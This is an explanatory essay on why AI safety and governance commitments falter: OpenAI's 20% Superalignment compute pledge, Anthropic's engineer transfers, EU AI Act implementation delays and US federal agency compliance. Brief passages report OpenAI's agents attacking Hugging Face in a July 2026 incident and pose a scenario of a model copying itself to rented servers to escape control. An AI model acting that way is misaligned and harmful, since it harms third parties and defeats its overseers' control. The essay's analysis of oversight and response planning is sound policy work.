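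Smith and colleagues overstate their result when they describe some practices as up to 14 times more likely under good conditions. The figure is an odds ratio of 14.44 for adversarial testing at companies with a generative AI policy, compared with companies without one. If 5% of people at companies without a policy did such testing, that ratio would imply about 43% at companies with one. That is just under nine times the share, which is still a very large difference. The policy may not have caused it, because a company that takes risks seriously is likely both to write a policy and to test its systems.

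The survey has other weaknesses. It relied on respondents' own reports, and Google funded the research. Only about half of the respondents were product managers by title, and many worked in manufacturing, retail or other industries that use AI tools without developing frontier models. Some answers were inconsistent. About 77% ticked unclear responsibility as a challenge, while 27% ticked "none" on the same list, so at least 12 people ticked both.

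### OpenAI's 20% computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI made a promise that seemed to avoid most of these problems. It announced a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over four years. "Compute" means the processing power used to train and run AI models. The pledge had two senior owners, the company's co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. It also had a number and a time limit, whereas the White House promise to empower trust and safety teams, as Wang and colleagues point out, did not specify what would count as keeping it.

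Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported that month, citing several people familiar with the team, that the group had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the group's requests for more chips. *Fortune* also reported that OpenAI had never clearly explained how to calculate the 20%.

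After Leike left, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do on safety and said it was committed to doing it. That summer, after US senators had asked about the pledge, he said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. He did not say how much it had used so far. His version also covered a wider range of work. The original announcement was about research on controlling far more capable systems, whereas safety work across a company could include filtering harmful requests to a product already on sale.

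A hypothetical example shows why the missing calculation mattered. Suppose a company has secured 1,000 chip-years of computing when it announces its commitment, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year. It owes the research team 200 chip-years over four years. An even split would provide 50 a year, but the company could provide 5 in the first year and 195 later without breaking its promise. The team's leaders could not prove a breach until the fourth year, and by then they might have left.

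The company's growth creates another ambiguity. If it has 2,000 chip-years available in the second year, the team's even share of 50 is only 2.5% of that year's supply. Researchers who remember the promise as "20% of our compute" would expect 400 chip-years. Managers and researchers could then both cite the announcement while arguing about whether the company was being generous or breaking its word.

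OpenAI needed an allocation rule that settled such disputes in advance. In the invented company, one such rule would reserve 12.5 chip-years for the team every quarter, or 200 over 16 quarters. Product groups could borrow unused chips only if the team's head agreed in writing, and would have to return the same amount within six months. An executive with no product to launch would report the team's actual use to the board each quarter.

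It can be reasonable to split the total unevenly, because a new team has to hire people and design experiments before it can use thousands of chips well, and idle chips waste money. The borrowing rule allows for this while keeping a record of how much the company owes. Without that record, the company would weigh each request separately against whatever product needs the same chips that week, and the product will usually have an earlier deadline and clearer revenue.

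### Anthropic's move of 150 engineers

In 2026 Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic reassigned particular employees, whereas OpenAI pledged a share of a future resource. The product groups lost those engineers immediately, and a manager can count who has moved without first agreeing on the total against which a share would be measured.

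But the number does not measure how much preventive work Anthropic gained. Reliability can mean keeping a service online for paying customers, which a company has commercial reasons to do anyway. Engineers who are good at building products may need months to learn security work. The move came in the same year as the company's pauses in some training environments, so it could be a temporary response to pressure.

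A transfer becomes an institutional practice only if the new teams keep their staff when the next big product needs engineers. They would need permanent positions in the security, reliability and privacy budgets, and a manager who can refuse to send people back. If half of the 150 returned to product work after six months, the company would have completed a useful project without changing its routine. OpenAI's pledge had the opposite weakness, because it covered four years but did not guarantee the team any particular amount in the first year.

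### Were the promises meant to be kept?

Decoupling can happen even in a company whose leaders meant what they said. A more cynical explanation is that companies make such promises for their reputation and never expect to keep them, which critics call "ethics washing". Deng and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2024 in which organisations adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations. The survey by Smith and colleagues also fits this explanation, since a company that only wanted to look responsible would favour practices that need few resources. But those practices would also be more common in a sincere company with poor management, because employees can do them without anyone's approval.

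*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes a separate term for oversight that exists formally but has little influence on decisions. In its account of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, competition shortens reviews and makes it harder for staff to escalate concerns, even if nobody set out to deceive the public. The distinction is useful, but the evidence consists of company documents, public statements and reports about the companies. An ethics team that has lost its influence is hard to distinguish from outside from one that never had any. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to find a launch that the team once changed and a similar one, under more pressure, that it could not change.

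Ali and colleagues reject a simple ethics-washing account because staff did sometimes get products changed, especially when they joined early. One interviewee reasoned that leaders must have supported the work to some extent or her team would not have existed. However, they also suggest that the staff's lack of authority and resources may mean the role was intended to be symbolic. A company might be happy for its ethics staff to make small improvements as long as they never delay anything important.

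Better evidence would come from inside the company:

| Evidence | What insincerity would predict | What organisational failure would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Plans from before the announcement | No budget or schedule, or messages that treat the promise as publicity | A real plan that later lost out to other work |
| Decisions on the team's requests | The executives who made the promise refuse them | Middle managers refuse them, or nobody has the authority to approve them |
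| Response when leaders learn of the shortfall | They deny it or quietly redefine the promise | They set a clearer rule and make up the difference |

Some public evidence about OpenAI's pledge bears on the second and third rows. *Fortune*'s sources said leaders had refused the requests, which counts somewhat against a simple breakdown lower in the company, though the leaders may have believed they could provide the computing power later in the four years. Altman's restatement broadened the promise without reporting any use of chips, which looks more like redefinition than repair. But a company that wanted only good publicity could have promised "substantial resources" instead of a number that journalists would ask about a year later.

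The missing evidence is mostly in the first row. A June 2023 computing budget that set aside chips for the team would strongly suggest that OpenAI intended to deliver, while a budget that didn't would be harder to reconcile with that intention. Companies rarely publish such documents, so they tend to emerge only through lawsuits, official investigations or leaks.

The company may also have had no single intention. Sutskever and Leike could have been sincere, the communications staff could have liked the headline, and the people who allocated chips could have regarded 20% as an aspiration. Leaders are more clearly responsible once a team has told them it is short of chips. If they still decline to set a rule, they can no longer blame confusion over the calculation. They may want to keep their options open in a fast-moving market, which isn't proof of bad faith, but they are then choosing flexibility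 over the promise.

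## Coordination across public bodies

Many commitments need work from several organisations that do not answer to one another. Even if each has a budget and someone willing to take responsibility for its own part, the commitment can still stall between them.

Suppose a government promises to test every AI tool that ranks emergency calls before ambulance services use it. Everyone involved supports the promise. The health ministry cares most about waiting times, so it asks for a quick test, while the data protection regulator cares most about callers' privacy and will release recordings only after a long review. The medical devices regulator has offered to run the tests once there is a national standard, but the standards committee is waiting for the ministry to say which mistakes matter most, and the ministry is waiting for the medical devices regulator's advice on that. Each ambulance service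 would pay for its own tests, but most of the savings from better triage would go to hospitals. Each body has a reasonable explanation for the delay, but the government named no one who could settle these questions, so a year later no test has taken place.

### Ten agreements in a row

Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky described this kind of failure in *Implementation* (1973), their book about a federal economic development programme in Oakland, California. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, a later essay on the book, they blamed the failure mainly on "the complexity of joint action". The programme needed approvals from many participants and then had to keep each agreement in force. A clearance point is a step where another body must agree or act before implementation can continue.

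Pressman and Wildavsky multiplied the chances of getting through each point. Suppose a policy has to pass ten clearance points with a 90% chance of success at each, and one refusal ends it. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of completing all ten is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The policy will probably fail, although every body is very likely to agree. Its chances fall below half at the seventh point.

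Elinor Bowen objected in 1982 that a refusal is rarely final, because bodies can try again. If a second attempt also has a 90% chance, both attempts fail only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and all ten succeed about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Bowen also pointed out that agreements influence each other. A hesitant body may join once others have signed, and officials can combine several clearances into one negotiation. Small changes in these assumptions have large effects:

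| Assumption about the ten steps | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| 90% each, one attempt | 35% |
| 90% each, with a second attempt that has a 90% chance | 90% |
| 90% each, with a second attempt that has a 50% chance | 60% |
| 90% for the first step, 98% for each later one, one attempt | 75% |
| Officials combine the steps into five packages at 90% each, one attempt | 59% |

Retries also take time. With ten steps and a 10% chance of refusal at each, one step on average needs a second attempt. If each second attempt takes six months and the steps happen one after another, the average delay is six months, so a policy that Bowen would expect to succeed can still be late.

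None of these percentages comes from observing real programmes. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for the original probabilities and concluded that the model fits only one special case of implementation. The arithmetic is useful for working out what an assumption implies, but it can't forecast how a particular law will fare.

### Who does what under the EU AI Act

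The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties that apply in stages. The strictest rules for AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act divides the work of making these rules effective among several kinds of body:

| Body | Main job |
|---|---|
| European Commission | Supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, through its AI Office, and publishes guidelines |
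| Member states | Choose and fund national authorities, and pass laws that give them powers |
| Market surveillance authorities | Inspect AI systems and order companies to correct them |
| Notifying authorities | Approve and monitor the organisations that certify certain high-risk systems |
| Fundamental rights authorities | Enforce existing rights law, with access to documents about high-risk systems |
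| European standards bodies | Write technical standards that companies can follow to show that they comply |

A company that sells a CV-ranking tool across Europe depends on nearly all of them. It needs guidelines to tell whether its tool is high-risk, a standard to build to, and an authority that can answer its questions.

Inspections can also benefit countries that don't pay for them. If Lithuanian inspectors find that the tool marks down older applicants, their work can protect people in the other 26 EU countries too, but Lithuania pays for the inspectors. Every government therefore has some reason to let a neighbour build the expertise first.

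Governments can assign national work under the AI Act to one body or many. According to the Future of Life Institute, which tracks national implementation, Cyprus gave one commissioner both main roles, while Ireland made 15 existing bodies market surveillance authorities. The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* counts every regulator of products that might contain AI, including the Greek recycling agency. It also counts 208 fundamental rights authorities and warns that these bodies could each interpret the Act differently. To resolve such conflicts, the Commission or another country can object when one country orders a company to correct a product, and the Commission then decides whether the order was justified.

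### Missed deadlines

| Task | Responsible | Original date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a list of fundamental rights authorities | Member states | 2 November 2024 | Two states were still late in May 2025, and all 27 had finished by June 2026 |
| Designate market surveillance and notifying authorities | Member states | 2 August 2025 | 11 of 27 had finished by November 2026 |
| Issue guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Commission | 2 February 2026 | The Commission was still consulting on a draft in June 2026 |
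| Comply with most high-risk duties | Companies and users of AI | 2 August 2026 | Legislators moved the date to 2 December 2027 |
| Comply with high-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Companies and users of AI | 2 August 2027 | Legislators moved the date to 2 August 2028 |

The latest count of national authorities, from 9 November 2026, is in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report. The Commission confirmed that Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had not chosen an authority. Ten other governments had made a provisional decision that still needed formal approval. So 15 months after the deadline, 11 of the 27 member states had finished.

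There were warning signs before the deadline. In May, Euronews (2025) found that it was unclear which authority at least half of the member states would choose. Most had sent ministry officials to that spring's meeting of the AI Board, where national representatives coordinate their work, and only five had sent a regulator. One week before the deadline, most states were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025).

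Progress since then has been slow, though the following counts are not strictly comparable. Soon after the deadline, ECO's *Portugal is not alone* reported that seven countries had appointed a regulator. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026, and the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries with both kinds of authority in June.

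These sources use "appointed" differently. Latvia and Luxembourg are among ECO's seven, but ten months later the Future of Life Institute still classed both as partly finished. It also put Hungary among the nine, whereas the Commission's November count has Hungary without an authority. Spain set up an AI supervisory agency in 2023, two years early, but the institute still counts it as partly finished because its notifying authority exists only in a draft law. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (August 2026) reported that Denmark had yet to name a national supervisor, although a Danish law had given three bodies that role a year earlier. CMS concluded that the states had complied because the Commission had published a list of about 2,000 authorities. Most of those were existing product regulators, and a government can have dozens of them without having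 decided who supervises AI.

### Independent steps or shared delays?

Pressman and Wildavsky's version fits the EU case poorly because one country's failure to designate an authority doesn't block the others. Cyprus can inspect AI systems while Austria has no authority. The number of countries doesn't explain the result either. If each country had an independent 90% chance of meeting the August 2025 deadline, all 27 would have met it only about 6% of the time, but around 24 would have been on time. ECO counted seven, so most governments must have been individually unlikely to finish by then.

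Bowen's retries fit better, because states kept working after they missed a deadline. Italy and Hungary had not identified their fundamental rights authorities on time, as Euronews (2025) reported from Commission data, but they did so later. That task mostly meant listing offices that already existed, whereas designating a market surveillance authority takes a law, new powers and money. On the rough counts above, 20 states had not finished in August 2025, and 16 still had not in November 2026. A second attempt evidently had a much lower chance of success than the 90% Bowen gives.

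Bowen was also right that public bodies influence each other, but here they often gave each other reasons to wait. In November 2026 the Commission pressed Estonia to set up its oversight quickly. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that the responsible minister, Liisa Pakosta, attributed the delay partly to the EU having changed its AI legislation in the meantime. She expected the decisions could come at the start of the next parliament's term, and she would have preferred a single EU authority. A government that hopes Brussels will take over a job has little reason to hire people for it, and with 16 governments late, none stands out for its delay.

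The Commission can take legal action against a member state that misses a deadline, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked it to do so, but it may not act quickly. On 19 November 2026, it opened proceedings against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to designate authorities under the EU's deforestation law, almost three years after their deadline of 30 December 2023 (EUbusiness, *November 2026 EU infringements package*, 2026). At that pace, the first letters about AI authorities would go out in mid-2028. In comments on the amendments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland supported considering a German suggestion to allow more time, either by extending the deadline for setting up national supervision or by waiting for a period before starting proceedings.

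Hostility to AI regulation can't be the whole explanation, because delays have also affected an AI project that governments want for economic reasons. The EU has a €30 billion programme to support seven large AI computing centres, and in late October 2026 its managers extended the deadline for bids because of administrative delays in the member states.

The Commission's own supervision of general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026, probably in part because one body had the job and did not need 27 governments to pass laws first. The punctual start is little evidence of how well the Commission will do the work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of the unit that evaluates models, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

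### How the Omnibus moved the dates

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. EU legislators justified it partly on the grounds that late standards and late national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk duties start some months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest start dates.

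*EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that national governments found the proposed approach to the delay short on clear criteria, predictability and involvement of national authorities. Some asked what would happen if the tools were still missing at the end of the extra time.

The final law set fixed dates. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, delays of 16 and 12 months. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the standards may not exist by then. Tying the start date to the standards' readiness would have avoided that problem, but anyone who wanted a later start would then have benefited from slow work on the standards.

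The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review, only six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied. Legislators had combined the delay with other changes, and one round of talks broke down over whether to move AI in products such as machinery out of the Act's main regime and leave it to existing product laws. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted lighter rules for industrial AI and that Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation". Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator for the European Parliament, warned that a complete shift would split one framework into "twelve separate compliance logics". Bowen suggested packaging as one way to reduce the number of clearance points, but a dispute over one item in a package holds up all the others, as it did here.

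### Was the delay prudent?

The case for delay is strongest for a company trying to comply. In early summer 2026, the maker of a CV-ranking tool had no final guidelines on which systems were high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* gives 23 June as the closing date for comments on the draft, less than six weeks before the duties were due to start. The company also lacked the European standards it had expected to follow, and most countries had not finished appointing the authority that would judge its work. It would have had to guess what the law required, pay for tests and documents based on that guess, and perhaps redo them a year later. Enforcing the duties under those conditions could easily have produced decoupling, with companies filing paperwork that did little for job applicants.

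Critics saw the delay as a reward for lateness. In September 2025, before the Commission had published its proposal, 31 civil society organisations objected that almost no member state had done what the Act required. EDRi published their letter in *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (2025), under a headline that accuses the Commission of encouraging the states. A postponement also penalises companies that prepared on time, because they have already spent money that slower competitors can keep for another year. The public also loses some protection. If a biased hiring tool rejects someone in early 2027, that person can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but the tool's maker will not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

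There is a good argument for delaying duties that depend on missing standards and guidelines. The governments that were late to choose a regulator don't have that excuse, because they needed no technical standard to do it. The Omnibus can't be the reason they missed the August 2025 deadline either, since the Commission proposed it three months later. By missing the deadline, they also helped create one of the reasons for postponement. The value of the extra time depends on what the standards bodies, the Commission and the 16 remaining governments finish before December 2027. If they are no further along by then, companies can make the same case for another delay.

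### Ninety-four requirements in the United States

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal bodies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identified 94 AI requirements that applied or had effects across the federal government as of July 2025. They came from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. GAO also described ten oversight and advisory groups that help carry out or oversee federal AI work.

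These numbers do not establish that there is confusion. GAO described the requirements and the groups, but did not assess whether there were too many. Most of the 94 requirements are not safety commitments. They include setting up an AI training programme, reviewing a scholarship scheme and removing barriers to the use of AI. Failure to meet one requirement also need not block the others. Ninety-four steps at 99% each would have a 39% chance of all succeeding, but an agency can publish its annual list of AI uses even if the National Science Foundation has not reviewed the scholarships. Many of the requirements also name one responsible body, which is clearer than giving a single broad duty to everyone.

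A better measure would be the number of requirements that one body can't meet until another acts. In its 2023 audit, for example, GAO found that agencies could not write their required plans for complying with guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees them for the president, because OMB had not issued the guidance. This dependence on OMB is a clearance point, and would be one even if the government had only two AI requirements.

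At least five of the ten groups have coordination in their remit. One of these is a subcommittee that reports to a committee on technology while acting as the "operations and implementation arm" of a separate select committee on AI. This arrangement can work if the two committees deal with different matters, but an official trying to resolve a disagreement may not know which one decides. An auditor could check whether the overlap causes trouble by recording how long a few disputed decisions took and who finally made each one. OMB and the White House science office declined to meet GAO's auditors, although the science office sent written comments.

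Frequent changes to the rules may do more damage than the number of rules. An executive order of October 2023 contained more than 100 requirements for agencies, and a new president rescinded it in January 2025. OMB then replaced its two main memoranda on AI that April, one of them after only seven months. An agency that had waited a year for others to act would have avoided some work, which gives agencies a reason to delay acting on the next set of rules.

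### Responding when prevention fails

So far the bodies involved have tried to prevent harm. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' policies neglect what happens after harm occurs. A frontier safety framework covers only its own company's decisions. A cloud provider, a power company or a government agency cannot learn from it what the others will do if a dangerous model escapes control, so they may first discuss this during the emergency.

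Part of Mengesha's explanation is economic, and that part also applies to prevention. The benefits are shared, but whoever slows development or keeps staff on standby bears the burden alone. Companies also gain from staying vague about their plans, since a published plan limits what they can do later.

Other fields have arrangements for coordinating across public bodies. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain health threats within set times, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a common scale for classifying nuclear incidents. Mengesha accepts that coordination is harder for AI, because its harms often lack clear boundaries and these older systems had decades to develop.

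The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file what they would do, when, and with what resources. Suppose one scenario is a model that copies itself to rented servers. The developer's plan relies on the cloud provider shutting those servers down within an hour, but the provider's plan requires a court order, which takes at least a day. Neither company would notice the conflict from its own plan, but the registry's reviewers could, and the companies could then agree on a faster procedure before they needed it.

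The authority could encourage good filings by offering access to public computing resources, eligibility for government contracts or lighter regulation. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. A minimal version would need only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

Mengesha lists several ways this could go wrong. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, or companies might influence the choice. Organisations might treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation, or file one that they can't or won't carry out. Rewards for well-written plans would make that last problem worse, because the authority can judge the writing long before it sees how the organisation responds. Bonds would help only if someone could establish that a trigger had been reached, which is hard when thresholds are vague. The registry would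 also be another public body that depends on others to do its work.

The evidence for the proposal is indirect. Mengesha cites experiments in which people stopped contributing to a shared fund against climate disaster when they did not know how much was needed to prevent it. Participants in a registry would learn how others plan to respond, but not where the danger begins, which is what people in the experiments did not know. Mengesha also says that current frameworks contain firm commitments to halt if safeguards are inadequate, but this has not been true of Anthropic's framework since February 2026.

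An incident in July 2026 does support the basic complaint. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its incident report and *Fortune*. If both companies had filed plans for an attack of unknown origin, OpenAI's might have included checking its running tests as soon as a victim reported an attack. But the panel would have had to think of that scenario beforehand.

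## Administrative capacity in government

A public body may have a clear duty and need nobody else's agreement, yet still fail to act because it lacks staff, skills, money, authority, information or continuity. Suppose a benefits agency has to test every AI tool that helps decide disability claims, watch for harmful errors afterwards, and switch off any tool that fails. The table shows what might go wrong if the agency lacked just one of these resources.

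| What the agency lacks | What happens |
|---|---|
| Staff | One person has to test 20 tools, so most stay in use untested |
| Skills | Staff accept the supplier's accuracy figure without noticing that the supplier tested only younger applicants |
| Money | Testers know what data they need but can't pay anyone to label it |
| Authority | Testers find that a tool wrongly rejects people with rare conditions, but the claims division keeps using it |
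| Information | Nobody has a complete list of tools, so one that a regional office bought goes untested |
| Continuity | The head of testing leaves, and nobody can explain why the agency approved a tool two years ago |

More money would solve some of these problems faster than others. The agency could buy labelled data this month, but hiring a specialist might take a year. Giving testers the power to switch off a tool costs almost nothing until they use it. The agency needs to list its tools first, because it can't work out how many testers to hire until it knows what they will test.

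US federal agencies are a useful case because researchers and journalists have checked their compliance with similar AI duties several times since 2022, including after a change of president.

### Three mandates and 45 requirements

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examined two executive orders and one law, all binding. The first order, from February 2019, promoted American AI research and required agencies to review how they regulated AI. The second, from December 2020, set principles for the government's own use of AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required guidance for agencies and steps towards recruiting AI specialists.

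The researchers divided these texts into 45 requirements, leaving out one that was not yet due. In October and November 2022, they searched for public evidence that the responsible body had carried out each one. They gave credit for late work and resolved ambiguity in the agencies' favour, but could confirm only 12 of the 45, or 27%. The paper's main text gives 11, but its detailed tables add up to 12, which matches the percentage.

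| | Confirmed as done | Judged not done | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements with a deadline | 7 | 7 | 12 | 26 |
| Requirements without one | 5 | 0 | 14 | 19 |

There was evidence that agencies had carried out about a quarter of each group. All seven definite failures had deadlines, partly because it is hard to show that an agency has failed to do something with no deadline. The true rate is very uncertain, and would be 84% if agencies had carried out all 26 of the unknowns without it being recorded.

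Some of the missed requirements concerned staffing. The Act required the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, to create a job category for AI work and estimate how many AI staff each agency needed. Both were due by July 2022, but the researchers had found neither by November 2022. Agencies therefore had no official estimate to cite when arguing for more specialists.

The 2019 order also required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans covering their authority over AI in the industries they regulate. OMB, the president's budget office, issued its instructions about 16 months late and set a new deadline of May 2021. Eighteen months after that deadline, Lawrence and colleagues could find plans from five of 41 agencies. They had to estimate the total because the government had not published a list of the agencies covered, and a member of the responsible committee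 did not answer when they asked.

The five plans varied widely in detail. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 laws that gave it some authority over AI, 32 collections of relevant information and four planned regulatory actions. The researchers think it could do this because it had already done substantial work on an AI strategy. In a count of published plans, these two departments look equally compliant.

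The 2020 order required agencies to publish an inventory of their own uses of AI. Of 220 agencies and sub-agencies that the order might have covered, 168 had no published entries, though many may have had no AI to report. But among 49 that an earlier study had found using AI, 23 (47%) had published nothing.

Published inventories also had gaps. Customs and Border Protection left out a facial recognition system for travellers, even though it had a public website about the technology. The Department of Energy's inventory listed 45 AI uses from three offices, while another of its offices had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. Some of those projects may have been exempt as research, but the department evidently did not have a complete public list.

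Lawrence and colleagues conclude that agencies lacked expertise, staff and committed leadership, and that vague rules made the problem worse. They cite an estimate that under 2% of new machine-learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60% went into industry. But they did not measure staffing or budgets at the agencies they assessed, so they inferred the lack of capacity from the agencies' poor results.

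They also acknowledge other explanations. President Trump signed the second order after losing the 2020 election, so agencies may have doubted it would last. Agencies may also do more when compliance helps them argue for funding. NOAA, the weather and oceans agency, listed 36 AI uses, most of the Commerce Department's total, and later received more money for AI-related work.

After the researchers released an early version of their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies published an inventory or explained that they had nothing to report. Some may have been about to do so anyway. But if the criticism prompted them, they did the work without more staff or funding, which suggests that limited capacity was not the only obstacle.

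### From 12% to 86%

Later results were much better. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, led to a March 2024 OMB memorandum on how agencies should use AI. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. By 24 September 2024, it also had to publish a compliance plan or a statement that it did not use the kinds of AI the memorandum covered.

*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), from the same Stanford group as the earlier paper, covers 266 agencies and uses information available by 20 October 2024. It reports a rise in published plans from 12% to 86%. The 86% represents 30 of 35 large agencies. These were the 24 Chief Financial Officers Act (CFO Act) agencies, over whose financial management OMB has greater authority, and 11 others with at least 1,000 employees.

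The two groups are not directly comparable, because the 41 agencies in the first study included small regulators such as the Federal Maritime Commission, which the second percentage leaves out. Across all 86 top-level bodies in the second study, large and small, 55 (64%) had published something. The documents also differed. In 2022 the researchers looked for plans about regulating other people's AI, which required a legal review of an agency's powers. The 2024 plans concerned the agency's own AI, and an agency with no AI could comply with a short statement.

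A fairer comparison uses the 19 CFO Act agencies that appear in both groups. Five of them had published a plan in 2022, and all 19 had done so in 2024. The two counts cover different documents, but the improvement is large, and the second count took place less than four weeks after the deadline, while the first took place 18 months after.

Several changes could explain the improvement. OMB had appointed a director of AI and told agencies to publish their plans at a standard web address, and the White House listed the plans in one place. Public interest in AI had also grown enormously since the first study. Wang and colleagues credit better leadership from the White House, but they note that these influences are difficult to separate.

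Researchers could identify 80 of the new chief AI officers, including 33 at the 35 large agencies. Seventy-one of the 80 already held another post, often running the agency's computer systems or data, which left them less time for the AI role. Only one agency, the Justice Department, had hired someone from outside government, a computer science professor.

Adding the chief AI officer role to an existing official's job has advantages. The official already knows the agency's systems, and some officers told the researchers that a small agency didn't have enough AI work for a full-time post. Officers in larger agencies saw more need for a dedicated role because they also had to answer questions from Congress, auditors and journalists. One interviewee thought the council of chief AI officers knew too little about AI. The 2024 memorandum required these officers to be senior, which gave them some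 authority but not time or technical staff.

### What agencies asked Congress to fund

Publishing a plan takes little effort, so budget requests better indicate whether agencies expected to do additional work. Wang and colleagues searched the requests for the fiscal year starting in October 2024. Ninety-four of the 266 agencies (35%) mentioned AI activities, and 60 gave them a separate budget line. Only 20 asked for staff to support their chief AI officer, and almost all of those asked for between one and nine people.

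The Department of Defense requested $435 million for its digital and AI office, which dates from 2022 and has a much wider remit than compliance. Other agencies that requested money for their chief AI officer's operations asked for an average of $270,000, which might pay for one or two specialists.

Suppose a specialist needs six weeks to test one AI tool properly and assess its effects on the public. An agency with 20 tools would then need 120 weeks of work, or about two and a half specialists for a year. Monitoring the tools once they are in use would take more time.

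The budget figures are requests, so they don't show what Congress provided. The researchers found budget documents for only 240 of the agencies, and an agency can pay for AI oversight from its general technology budget without mentioning it. OMB also issued its memorandum in March 2024, when agencies would already have drafted most of their requests for that year.

Agencies complained about resources. Of the 42 that published full compliance plans, 28 identified barriers to using AI responsibly. Commerce described AI governance as "broadly unfunded". Several agencies reported waiting for security approval of the cloud services they needed, a delay that a larger agency budget would not necessarily shorten. Treasury complained that federal definitions of AI kept changing.

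### A new president and a new memorandum

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The OMB memorandum based on the order lasted until 3 April, when OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced it. The new memorandum put far more emphasis on adopting AI quickly and cutting "bureaucratic bottlenecks", but agencies still had to keep a chief AI officer, publish compliance plans and update their inventories every year.

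These duties survived partly because Congress had put some of them into law. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance of this kind, and a 2022 law required agencies to maintain inventories. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress but cannot repeal a law without it. The inventory duty began under Trump in 2020, continued under Biden and remained in force when Trump returned.

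M-25-21 also kept minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, such as a tool that helps decide who receives a benefit. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using any AI that did not comply. The 2024 memorandum had set a deadline of 1 December 2024 for similar safeguards, so an agency that missed the first date effectively gained another 16 months.

The new memorandum told agencies to "allocate appropriate resources" to these changes and to use existing tools, processes and staff for AI governance whenever possible, to avoid creating more bureaucracy. Agencies that already had good testers could reuse them, but the memorandum gave no additional money to agencies without any.

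The next round of compliance plans suggests that the progress of 2024 was fragile. The plans were due by 30 September 2025, along with new AI strategies from the CFO Act agencies. *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), from the federal technology news site FedScoop, reports finding about 20 plans. Nine of the roughly two dozen CFO Act agencies had published neither document, and two more had published only a strategy. That leaves about 13 with a compliance plan, whereas 19 had met the 2024 deadline and all 24 had published within weeks of it.

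A government shutdown began the day after the 2025 deadline, and NASA and the Justice Department mentioned it when FedScoop asked about their missing documents. The shutdown can't explain why they missed the deadline, though staff may have been preparing for it in the final days. Agencies also had to write a strategy for the first time, so they had more work than in 2024.

The published plans described mostly the same barriers as a year earlier, including poor data, old computer systems and too few people with AI skills. The Energy Department repeated its complaint about slow security approvals in almost the same words. But some agencies had made progress. Homeland Security, for example, had created the risk management framework it promised in its previous plan.

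The White House's AI website no longer listed the chief AI officers, so finding out who held the job meant searching each agency's documents. Several of the officers had also changed. At the Office of Personnel Management, the head of AI had left and an acting official had taken over.

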